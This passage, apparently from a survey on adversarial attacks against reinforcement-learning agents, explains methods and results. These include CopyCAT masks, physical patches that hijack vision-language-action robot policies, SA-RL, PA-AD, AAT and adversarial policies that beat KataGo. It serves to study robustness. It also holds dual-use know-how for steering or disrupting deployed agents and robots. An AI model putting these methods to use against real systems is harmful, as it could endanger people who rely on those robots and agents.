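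Xiao and colleagues also tried using only a fifth of the first $k$ frames. Choosing the frames with the highest variance in Q-values did more damage than choosing those with the lowest. Their proof that high-variance frames are better targets assumes that a larger variance means a larger loss from the attack, so the experiment is better evidence than the proof.

Computing this perturbation took the 5.3 seconds shown in the table, with the game paused. Without the pause, the Pong victim would make about 81 decisions in that time. Tekgul and Marchal report an average of 102 decisions across their victims and conclude that the attack cannot run in real time. But much of this delay looks avoidable. The attacker could compute each gradient as its frame arrives, in about 1.3 ms, and add it to a running average. The perturbation would then be ready almost as soon as frame $k$ has passed. In the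 MuJoCo tasks, the whole computation took only 20 ms, or about three time steps.

The objection is much stronger against the black-box version. With $k=60$ and a fifth of the frames selected, full finite differences take about 169,000 queries, which is more than a minute at 0.4 ms per query unless the attacker can process many queries in parallel. Xiao and colleagues still classify this version as real-time, apparently because the attacker computes the perturbation only once.

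### A mask for each action

A universal perturbation is strictly causal and can exploit everything in the victim's weights, but it is fixed, so the attacker can't save it for the moments that matter most or change it if the victim recovers.

The attacker can regain some control with several precomputed perturbations. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, compute one mask $\delta_a$ for each action $a$, intended to make the victim choose $a$ whatever it sees. The attacker collects 10,000 observations by watching the victim and then solves

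$$\max_{\|\delta_a\|_\infty<\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\pi\big(a\mid o_t+\delta_a,\ o_{1:t-1}\big)-\alpha\|\delta_a\|_2\Big].$$

The first term favors masks that make $a$ likely when the attacker changes only the newest frame. The second keeps the mask small. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$ but treats the term as a penalty.) During the episode, a second policy of the attacker's choice selects an action based on the game, and the attacker adds the corresponding mask to the current frame. The masks are fixed, but the choice of mask depends on what is happening in the game, so the attack is adaptive. Apart from adding the mask, the only computation during the episode is one forward pass through the second policy.

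To test how fully an attacker could control the victim, Hussenot and colleagues made DQNs follow Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on three games where Rainbow scores higher. If the victim's score rose to Rainbow's, the attacker was steering its play rather than just disrupting it. With $\epsilon$ of at least 0.04 and a small penalty, the victim took the attacker's chosen action more than 99% of the time and reached Rainbow's score.

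A success rate of 85% was not enough to match the score. If successes are independent, an attack with that rate has a 20% chance of producing ten intended actions in a row, compared with 90% for an attack with a 99% rate. One wrong action can also take the victim to a state the second policy would never have reached.

Hussenot and colleagues compared CopyCAT with a targeted FGSM attack on only the newest frame, so the attack did not rewrite the victim's memory. FGSM controlled at most about 75% of actions in Space Invaders and never brought the victim's score up to Rainbow's. The comparison favours CopyCAT, because FGSM takes a single gradient step while CopyCAT's masks come from a full optimisation. Each gradient takes 1.3 ms, so an attacker could take about twelve PGD steps on each new frame within Pong's time limit. Neither Hussenot and colleagues nor Tekgul and Marchal tested such an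 attack.

*ROOM* describes a way to make those few steps more effective by preparing a starting point in advance. The attacker computes perturbations for a sample of images and keeps the one that correlates best with the rest. PGD then starts from this perturbation instead of from zero and adjusts it to the live input. This made PGD up to 12 times faster. Attacks on small photographs succeeded more than 60% of the time at 200 images a second, which is fast enough for Atari games running at 60 frames a second. On the larger ImageNet photographs, the attack had to slow to 16 images a second to reach 60% success. These were targeted attacks on classifiers, so the speeds are only a rough guide to attacks on policies.

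CopyCAT also has a black-box version, in which the attacker trains masks on four substitute DQNs and then queries the victim to select the best masks. For each test, the attacker puts randomly chosen masks on the three older frames, because during play those frames would already carry masks from earlier steps. The attack worked, but less well than when the attacker had the victim's weights.

### Attacks in one short burst

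An attacker can also save effort by attacking only at critical moments. These are usually scattered throughout the episode, so the attacker needs access from start to finish. Krish and Rahmati (2025), in *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, consider this unrealistic and allow their attacker only a few consecutive steps. They also object that many attacks on critical moments take too long to compute. On MuJoCo robots, their method, SequΛ, did as much damage in one short window as attacks on scattered steps did. They also found situations in which attacks at sporadic key moments did too little damage.

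A simple model suggests why consecutive attacks work well against robots. Suppose each attack adds 1 to a robot's tilt, the policy corrects half the tilt at every step, and the robot falls if the tilt exceeds 1.8. Attacks on four consecutive steps bring the tilt to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and then 1.875, so the robot falls. If the attacks are five steps apart, the tilt never exceeds 1.04. In Pong, by contrast, one or two wrong moves as the ball arrives are enough to lose the point.

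A burst lasts for only a small part of an episode, so it has the practical advantage of needing only brief access. The attacker must still meet the deadline at each step of the burst.

### Patches in front of a robot's camera

All these attacks add numbers to the victim's input, so the attacker needs access to the software or the data link. A printed patch avoids the need for access and the deadline, because the robot's camera puts the perturbation into the image. The attacker can use any colours in the patch but can cover only a small part of the scene. The patch looks different as the camera or arm moves, so attackers usually optimise it over many simulated angles and positions.

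Researchers have tested such patches on vision-language-action (VLA) policies like OpenVLA and π0. Most of the tests are closed-loop, meaning that the robot's actions affect the next image it sees. The usual benchmark is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The researchers measure whether the robot completes its task, which is closer to measuring lost reward than to counting wrong actions.

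*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea of computing one perturbation from the start of an episode. The attacker sees the first $K$ frames and can read the model's attention maps, which show how heavily the model weighs each part of the image for each word of the instruction. The attacker places the patch where attention is highest, then optimises it to draw attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path.

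On OpenVLA in simulation, 33% to 83% of episodes failed with $K=10$, depending on the group of tasks. With $K=30$, 73% to 91% failed, and raising $K$ to 40 brought no further gain. Three earlier patch attacks, given the same 40 frames, caused 46% to 62% of episodes to fail. An attacker can pause a simulator to run 50 rounds of optimisation, but a real attacker would have to optimise the patch, print it and put it in place while the robot worked. Watching one episode and placing the patch before the next would be more practical.

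Other patches require less access to the victim. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) tests patches optimised entirely on Prismatic-7B, the public vision-language model from which OpenVLA descends. These patches cut OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO to about 35%, far below its rate with a random patch. The random patch is an important control because *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that unoptimised patches also made robots fail more often.

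The more specific goal of the attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) is to make the robot perform an action of the attacker's choice whenever the patch is in view. The attack has white-box and black-box versions. In the black-box version, the attacker can query the policy but sees only its actions.

Some of the tests used physical robots. Wang and colleagues report that their patch significantly reduced success rates there as well as in simulation.

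*TRAP* (2026) attacks policies that produce intermediate reasoning before they act. On a physical robot, with a patch flat on a table, the attacker controlled the robot through the whole task in 5 of 15 trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. When the patch served as a tablecloth or placemat with objects on top, two versions succeeded in 19 and 17 of 50 trials. Making a robot carry out the attacker's task takes more control than making it fail at its own.

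A printed patch cannot change during an episode, but the attacker can choose where to put it and when to show it. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), the same patch disrupts the robot's handling of whichever object the attacker places it on. An attacker could adapt to the episode without computing anything, by watching the robot and uncovering a patch at the right moment.

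## Attacks that adapt during an episode

An attacker who watches the episode can choose when to attack as well as what to change. Lin and colleagues, whose Pong example had a costly perturbation at step 84 and a harmless one at step 25, turned this difference into a rule, the strategically timed attack. The attacker measures how strongly the policy prefers its favourite action to its least favourite,

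$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a\mid s)-\min_a \pi(a\mid s),$$

and attacks only when $c(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$. For a DQN, the probabilities come from a softmax over the Q-values. Suppose a DQN playing Pong rates *up*, *stay* and *down* at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48 while the ball is far away. Then $c(s)$ is 0.007. When the ball is about to arrive, the ratings might be 0.9, −0.2 and −0.9, which gives 0.56. With $\beta=0.3$, the attacker ignores the first state and attacks in the second, pushing the policy towards *down*, its lowest-rated action.

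This rule let Lin and colleagues do as much damage as attacking on every step, with a quarter as many attacks. Applying it takes a single forward pass through the victim's network. A strong preference for one action suggests that the choice matters, but doesn't guarantee it. A policy that outputs probabilities can become nearly certain about a choice that barely affects the outcome, and the attacker then wastes attacks on it. The threshold also stays the same throughout the episode, regardless of how many attacks the attacker has left.

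### The attacker's decision process

A better attacker would plan ahead. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this setting by adding an attacker to an ordinary MDP, and calls the result a state-adversarial MDP. When the true state is $s$, the attacker shows the victim some $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, such as all inputs within $\epsilon$ of $s$. The victim chooses its action based on $\hat s$, but the environment transitions from the true state $s$.

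If the victim's policy $\pi$ is fixed, the attacker faces an MDP of its own. The victim takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid\hat s)$, and the environment then moves to $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. Summing over the actions gives

$$\hat p(s'\mid s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid \hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a).$$

The next state therefore depends only on $s$ and $\hat s$. This is the Markov property, with the false observation $\hat s$ in the role of the action. The attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Several actions may lead from $s$ to the same $s'$, so the formula averages over them, weighting each by how likely it is to have caused the move:

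$$\hat R(s,\hat s,s')=-\frac{\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\,p(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

For any $\hat s$ outside $B(s)$, the reward is a large negative constant, so the best attacker never breaks the limit.

Anything that solves an MDP will now find the strongest attack. The victim's value under that attack satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big].$$

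The attacker can start from any guess for $\tilde V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the errors shrink towards zero.

An attacker that plans ahead can choose a different attack from one that minimizes only the next reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step forward in an endless corridor, with $\gamma=0.9$, so its return is 10. At each step, a false reading can make it wait, which earns nothing, or go through a side door into a stairwell, which earns 1. A robot in the stairwell normally turns back, with no reward for that step, but a false reading there makes it fall, which gives a reward of $-20$ and ends the episode. An attacker that minimizes only the next reward makes the robot wait at every step, so the return is 0. An attacker that plans ahead sends it through the door and then makes it fall, so the return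 is $1-0.9\times 20=-17$.

| Action in the corridor | Reward now | Victim's own $Q^\pi$ | Expected return if the attacker plans ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward (no attack) | 1 | 10 | −14.3 |
| Wait | 0 | 9 | −15.3 |
| Side door | 1 | 9.1 | −17 |

An attacker who forces the action with the lowest $Q^\pi$ makes the robot wait at every step and reduces its return from 10 to 0. An attacker who plans ahead sends it through the side door and then makes it fall, for a return of $1-0.9\times 20=-17$. The victim's Q-values are exact in this example, but they give the return when no further attack follows. Repeating the calculation above, starting from values of zero, gives the −20 in the stairwell in the first round and the −17 in the second.

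Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker whose rule depends only on the current state, and left attackers with memory to future work. This assumption does not weaken the attacker when the victim is fixed and has no memory. The attacker's problem is then an MDP, and a standard result is that some optimal policy for an MDP needs only the current state and no randomness. The attack still adapts during an episode because the fixed rule produces false observations that change with the state.

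The "state" has to include everything relevant, however. If the victim has a frame stack, it must include the frames already in the victim's memory, with their perturbations. If the attacker may attack only $k$ more times, it must include $k$:

$$\tilde V_k(s)=\min\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma \tilde V_k(s')\mid s\big],\ \min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\tilde V_{k-1}(s')\mid \hat s\big]\Big\}.$$

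The first option is to wait, and the second is to use one attack. The falling thresholds in the three-stake example came from this kind of calculation, and Lin and colleagues' fixed $\beta$ is a rough substitute for it.

### The general version

McMahan and colleagues extend the result to attackers who can intervene at any of the four moments in a time step. They treat each moment as a separate step of a larger process, which they call a meta-MDP. The attacker's state records what has happened so far in the current time step, growing from $s$ to $(s,o)$, $(s,o,a)$ and finally $(s,o,a,r)$. The discount factor becomes $\gamma^{1/4}$, so that the four smaller steps together discount by $\gamma$. To rule out one type of attack, such as altering actions, they allow the attacker only the true value at that moment.

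The attacker's reward can be any function $g(s,a,r)$. Setting it to $-r$ gives the most damaging attack. To steer the victim toward a target policy instead, the attacker can set it to 1 whenever the victim's action matches that policy and 0 otherwise.

If the rewards take finitely many values, or the attacker cannot alter them, the size of the meta-MDP is polynomial in the size of the original problem. An attacker who knows the environment and the policy can therefore compute an optimal attack in polynomial time. An attacker who knows neither can learn an optimal attack from a polynomial number of interactions. By contrast, finding an optimal defence is NP-hard when the attacker can alter observations.

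"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states, observations and actions. The calculation is easy for a 10-by-10 grid. But a DQN's input has 28,224 pixels with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible inputs has about 68,000 digits, and no computer can list them. McMahan and colleagues also cover some problems with too many states to list, if both the environment and the policy are linear in a known set of features. Dividing each step into four helps here because each small step in the meta-MDP involves either the policy or the environment's transition probabilities, but not both. The formula for $\hat p$ multiplies the two, and the product of two linear functions is quadratic. A deep network isn't linear in this sense, so attacks on real policies have to use approximate solutions, without the guarantee.

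### A gridworld with no neural network

Adversarial examples exploit how neural networks respond to small changes, but a policy can have a weakness even without a network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in a small gridworld. The victim earns 1 for reaching the target, which ends the episode, and loses 1 each time it runs into a trap. Its policy is a table listing the best action for every cell. The attacker can report any cell directly above, below, left or right of the true one.

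The victim easily reaches the target without an attack, but under the optimal attack it repeatedly runs into a trap and never arrives. The paper gives the victim's reward as $-\infty$, which must be the undiscounted total, because the discounted total cannot fall below −10 with the stated discount factor of 0.9.

A four-cell grid illustrates how this works. Cell A is at the top left and cell B at the top right. The trap is below A, the target is below B, and a wall separates the trap from the target. The best policy is to go right from A, down from B, and up from the trap.

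1. The victim is in A. The attacker reports B, so the victim moves down and falls into the trap.
2. The attacker reports the trap truthfully, and the victim climbs back up to A.
3. The attacker reports B again.

If each fall gives a reward of $-1$, the victim's discounted return from A is $-1-0.81-0.81^2-\dots\approx-5.3$, compared with 0.9 without the attack. The attacker only has to lie every other step. Every entry in the victim's table is correct, but taking the right action for B while in A causes a fall, and a victim that uses only the latest report can't tell the two states apart. A victim with memory could, because the only way out of the trap leads to A. In the original gridworld, a policy with memory that was computed to counter this particular attacker got close to the perfect reward.

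The gridworld budget allows large changes. Reporting a neighbouring cell shows the victim a different state, like redrawing the ball elsewhere on the screen in Pong. A change of 0.001 per pixel cannot do that, so an attack of that size has to exploit the network. Zhang and colleagues think the network is probably the main source of weakness in Atari games. The gridworld is a better guide to robots that receive a few sensor readings, because a small error in those readings can describe a different real position.

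### Learning the attack by trial and error

For environments too large for a table, Zhang and colleagues train a second neural network to attack the victim. Later researchers call this method SA-RL.

1. The attacker's network reads the true state $s$ and outputs a perturbation $\Delta$.
2. The attacker clips $s+\Delta$ to the permitted set and passes the result to the victim.
3. The victim acts. The attacker records $s$, $\Delta$, the next state, and the negative of the victim's reward.
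4. After each batch of steps, the attacker updates its own network with PPO, which makes perturbations more likely if larger losses followed them.

The attacker trains with PPO using only the outcomes, with the victim running as part of the environment. It doesn't compute gradients through the victim or need the victim's weights or scores. The attack is black-box, causal and adaptive. The attacker does need to see the true state and the victim's reward, and to alter the observations throughout many training episodes.

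Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks for this attack because a network trained by trial and error may never reach the optimum. They trained attackers with many settings and reported the attacker that lowered the victim's return most. This suits a developer who wants to know the worst case, but a real attacker would need as many attempts to find those settings.

### PA-AD: a director and an actor

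SA-RL has to learn what number to add to every entry of the input. This is manageable for Hopper, a simulated robot with 11 sensor readings, but a game screen has thousands of pixels, and trial and error reveals very little about each one. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) solves this with an attack called PA-AD, which splits the task between a "director" that learns what to make the victim do and an "actor" that works out how to alter the input to achieve it.

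A false observation can affect the environment only through the victim's choice of action, so the director needs to consider only the policy's action probabilities. For a victim that samples its actions, the director outputs a direction, which is a list of changes to the probabilities that sum to zero. The actor then searches for the permitted input that moves the policy as far as possible in that direction. For a victim that always takes its top action, the director simply names an action $\hat a$, and the actor solves

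$$\max_{\tilde s\in B(s)}\Big[\pi(\hat a\mid\tilde s)-\max_{a\ne\hat a}\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\Big].$$

The actor uses the gradient of the victim's network and does not learn between steps. The director learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the victim's reward as its own reward, as in SA-RL. In an Atari game, the director chooses among at most 18 actions, whereas SA-RL must choose a whole image.

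Moving the policy as far as possible makes sense because the expected return in a given state is an average of action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and would lead to returns of 5, 4 and −10 given the attacker's later plans. The average is 3.2. Each 0.1 of probability moved from the first action to the third lowers it by 1.5, so a larger shift in the same direction does more harm. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director, paired with an actor that solves its own problem exactly, produces an optimal attack, though in practice the actor's search is approximate.

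### Returns at equal budgets

The table gives the average return over 50 episodes for PPO policies controlling four simulated MuJoCo robots. All attacks could change each sensor reading by at most 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. The PA-AD results come from Sun and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper.

| Attack | Victim's weights | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
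|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | No | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Snooping (Inkawhich and colleagues) | No | 2,234 | 2,786 | 1,637 | 3,668 |
| Gradient of the victim's critic | Yes | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| Maximal action difference | Yes | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | Yes | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| SA-RL | No | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
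| PA-AD | Yes | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

The maximal action difference attack changes the policy's output as much as possible at each step, whatever the consequences. Robust Sarsa trains a new estimate of the victim's Q-function and then pushes the policy towards actions with low values. Both come from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper.

SA-RL did more damage than every gradient attack on all four robots, without using the victim's weights. Its lead over Robust Sarsa was modest on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the strongest gradient attack nearly stopped the robot, while SA-RL made it run backwards, producing negative returns. The attack that used the victim's own critic did less damage than random noise on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

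PA-AD did the most damage on three robots, but SA-RL did more on HalfCheetah. PA-AD's largest lead was on Ant, which has 111 sensor readings, while the others have 11 or 17. This fits the argument that SA-RL works less well with large inputs.

The difference is much greater in Atari games. The victims are DQNs, and each return is an average over 1,000 episodes. In the "away from best action" column, the attacker lowers the probability of the victim's preferred action, as Huang and colleagues did.

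| Game | $\epsilon$ | No attack | Away from best action | Towards lowest Q | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |

SA-RL, trained for as many steps as PA-AD, did about as little damage as random noise. In four of the five games, aiming for the action with the lowest Q-value was less effective than just pushing the policy off its best action, probably because such small perturbations often can't force one particular action. PA-AD's director learns from experience which actions the actor can make the policy take.

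PA-AD's advantage over gradient attacks isn't always large. In Seaquest, adding momentum to the gradient attack's search for a perturbation brought its result to 2,337, almost the same as PA-AD's. The perturbations are extremely small. In Pong, their size of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of one grey level in an 8-bit image, so this attack, like that of Huang and colleagues, works only inside the victim's software.

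These comparisons use the same perturbation size for each attack, but the attacks need different amounts of preparation. The gradient attacks that use the victim's existing network can start on the first frame of the first episode, whereas SA-RL and PA-AD must first train an attacker against the victim.

### Attacks that use the history of the episode

More recent attacks still train on the victim's lost reward but change what the attacker learns to output or which inputs it uses. STAR (2025), discussed earlier, learns which sensor readings to perturb most and uses a gradient to set the direction. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT), which bases each perturbation on past states, actions and perturbations as well as the current state.

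AAT is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. It reads the recent past through three windows, which by default are 5, 10 and 20 steps long and all end at the current step. A mask prevents it from using later steps, so the attack is causal. The short window is meant to help it change the next action, and the long one is meant to help it pursue a plan.

It learns from recordings of earlier attacks. For each recorded perturbation $\delta$, it estimates the advantage

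$$A=Q(s,a,\delta)-V(s,a),$$

which measures how much more damage $\delta$ did than could normally be expected in that situation. These $Q$ and $V$ are the attacker's own estimates, separate from the victim's. Estimates for rare situations can be wildly high, so He and colleagues compress them to $\tilde A=A/(1+\lambda|A|)$, which never exceeds $1/\lambda$ in size. With $\lambda=1$, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09, and one of 10 becomes 0.91. During an attack, a separate network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match.

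The table shows average scores in Breakout over ten runs. In the black-box tests, the attacker had access to the game but prepared the attack on a substitute policy. AdvRL-GAN and TSGE are two other learned attacks.

| Attack | DQN, white-box | PPO, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 356 | 427 | 356 | 427 |
| FGSM | 34 | 41 | 118 | 130 |
| PA-AD | 46 | 66 | 98 | 100 |
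| AdvRL-GAN | 32 | 38 | 41 | 48 |
| TSGE | 6.4 | 34 | 44 | 89 |
| AAT | 6.6 | 6.9 | 28 | 20 |

AAT has its clearest lead in the black-box tests, but its overall advantage is smaller. He and colleagues report an average improvement of about 3% over earlier reward-based attacks. In Pong, against victims trained or designed to resist attacks, another method did more damage in 4 of 12 comparisons.

In He and colleagues' white-box tests, PA-AD did less damage than FGSM, although in Sun and colleagues' Breakout tests it beat a similar gradient attack, reducing the victim's score to 44, compared with 86. The two teams used different victims and measured the perturbation differently. Sun and colleagues limited the largest change to any pixel, while He and colleagues limited the overall (Euclidean) size of the change. Each team's attack also came out ahead in the comparison that team ran. Ranking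 the learned attacks would require an independent test with the same victims and perturbation budget for each attack.

He and colleagues attribute PA-AD's weaker results to its neglect of history, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. The best attack needs only the current state if the victim has no memory, the attacker sees the full state, and the only limit is a per-step budget. History can help when one of these conditions fails, and in practice the first two often do, since many victims keep a frame stack and a game screen hides part of the state. History may also help a network learn a good attack from limited data. Using three windows did work better than using one, which is evidence that a longer history helps this particular network, but not that the best possible attack without memory is weaker.

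In a football simulator, the victim's players often lost control of the ball under gradient attacks such as FGSM. Under AAT, they tended to pass it to the opposing team, which helped the opponents score.

AAT is also fast, with nearly all of its computation done before the episode. It generates a perturbation for Pong in about 1.6 ms, well within the limit of roughly 16 ms that Tekgul and Marchal calculated, although the two figures come from different hardware.

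### One episode and no simulator

An attack can be adaptive because its rule responds to the current state within an episode, or because the attacker improves the rule across episodes. In SA-RL, PA-AD and AAT, the attacker does both at different times, first learning a rule over many episodes and then applying the finished rule in the actual attack. McMahan and colleagues' learning result also requires learning across many episodes, because it treats each episode as an attack on a new victim with the same policy.

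Learning across episodes is hard outside a simulator. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained AAT on 20,000 recorded episodes. If each lasts a minute, that is nearly two weeks of continuous recording. The recordings also have to contain successful attacks. In Seaquest, AAT reduced a DQN's score from 2,385 to 360 when it learned from effective FGSM attacks, but only to 2,326 when it learned from random ones. To collect such recordings from a real system, an attacker would have to attack it thousands of times without anyone noticing or changing the policy.

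An attacker who gets one episode and has no simulator can still combine a gradient attack with Lin and colleagues' timing rule if they have a DQN's weights. Besides supplying gradients, the victim's Q-network has learned from millions of steps which mistakes lose the most reward, so the attacker doesn't have to learn this from the environment. But the Q-network's estimates leave out damage that takes two or more attacks to set up, as in the example of the robot in the corridor.

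Lin and colleagues' "enchanting attack" uses video of the environment to plan how to lure the victim into a chosen state. The attacker trains a model to predict future frames from a series of actions, using recordings that need not involve the victim. At each step of the episode, the attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted result is closest to the target, samples again around those, and repeats. The attacker then uses a perturbation to try to make the victim take the first action of the best sequence. The attacker makes a new plan at the next step, so one failed perturbation doesn't ruin the attack.

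This attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of five Atari games when the target was fewer than 40 steps ahead. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model's predictions were less accurate. Success was measured by the distance between whole images, which may overlook a small object in the wrong place, such as the ball in Pong. Evaluating thousands of predicted sequences before every action would also be difficult in real time.

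Without weights or video, the attacker must learn from the episode itself, which provides little feedback. A game of Pong has at most 41 points, far too few to train a network like SA-RL's but enough to choose between a few perturbations prepared in advance. Suppose one perturbation makes the victim lose 80% of points and another only 20%, and the attacker doesn't know which is which. Trying each for five points identifies the better one about 97% of the time and leaves much of the game in which to use it.

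## Attacks through the environment and other agents

Apart from printed patches, the attacks described so far require access to the victim's sensors, software or controls. A pedestrian has no such access to a self-driving car but can change what its camera records by stepping off the kerb. *Adversarial Policies* gives this example and that of a trader, who can place any order but cannot alter anyone else's. The trader's orders appear in the market data that a rival's program uses.

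An attack by a participant is necessarily causal, unless the attacker can replay the same random events in a simulator. It can also be adaptive, since the attacker sees how the victim responds. It needs no perturbation budget, because the rules of the game or the laws of physics limit what the attacker can do. For example, a pedestrian can change thousands of pixels by a large amount, but only in ways a human body allows.

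### Opponents that win without playing well

The victims in *Adversarial Policies* came from a public collection of policies for two-player games in the MuJoCo simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. The other two are sumo games, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "Ants". The victims had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps by self-play, in which each policy learns by playing against earlier versions of its opponent.

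The victim was frozen, so the attacker could train the other player with PPO, as in SA-RL. Training took 20 million steps, or about eight hours on four processor cores. The only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

In You Shall Not Pass, the trained blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker from the collection. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. To find out why, the researchers "masked" the runner by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position.

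| Blocker | Blocker's win rate if the runner sees it | Blocker's win rate if the runner is masked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

Masking the blocker's position made the runner worse against a normal blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The adversary therefore won by influencing what the runner observed, not by physically obstructing it. The runner did worse against the adversary when it had this extra information, whereas an ideal reasoner never does worse on average with more information, since it can ignore whatever doesn't help.

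A blocker that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win. The evidence for this is weaker in Kick and Defend, where such opponents won 30% to 50% of games.

In humanoid sumo, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring rather than lying down. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. The attack did much worse against Ants. The researchers suggest this is because an Ant observes fewer of its opponent's joint positions (15, compared with 24 for a humanoid). But an Ant's four legs also make it harder to topple, regardless of what it observes. The reported adversaries were the best of five training runs, so a typical run would probably have done less well.

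Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The humanoid policies were not especially good at their games, so their vulnerability might have come from poor training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. At 4,096 visits, it is much stronger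 than any human.

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights or gradients. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, but in the terms used here it is a black-box attack with unlimited queries. The adversary searches before it moves, using its own network for its turns in the search tree and KataGo's network for KataGo's turns, so it plans around KataGo's likely moves. The version used for the main results models KataGo as moving without search, which takes less computation but makes the predictions less accurate.

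The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. These wins depended on a computer-Go scoring rule that leaves hopeless stones on the board, though human players would agree to remove them. After Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

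They trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule in place. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows the results against KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
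|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from only 50 games and is compatible with a true rate of roughly 58% to 83%. More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

An opponent that beats KataGo might simply be better at Go. This one wasn't, because it lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. It had also used only about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. Game theorists measure this kind of weakness as exploitability:

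$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=v^*-\min_{\alpha}u(\pi,\alpha).$$

Here $u(\pi,\alpha)$ is the victim's expected result against opponent $\alpha$, and $v^*$ is the result that perfect play guarantees. If the players alternate colours, $v^*$ is a 50% win rate. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the adversary, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points. Any adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better one may exist.

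The adversary needs to query a copy of KataGo's network during a game, but a human can use the same strategy without one. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer assistance. Other people have since used it against several other leading programs. The adversary itself won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of theirs. Keeping a program's weights secret therefore gives limited protection if people can study a similar program.

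### How patched Go programs fared

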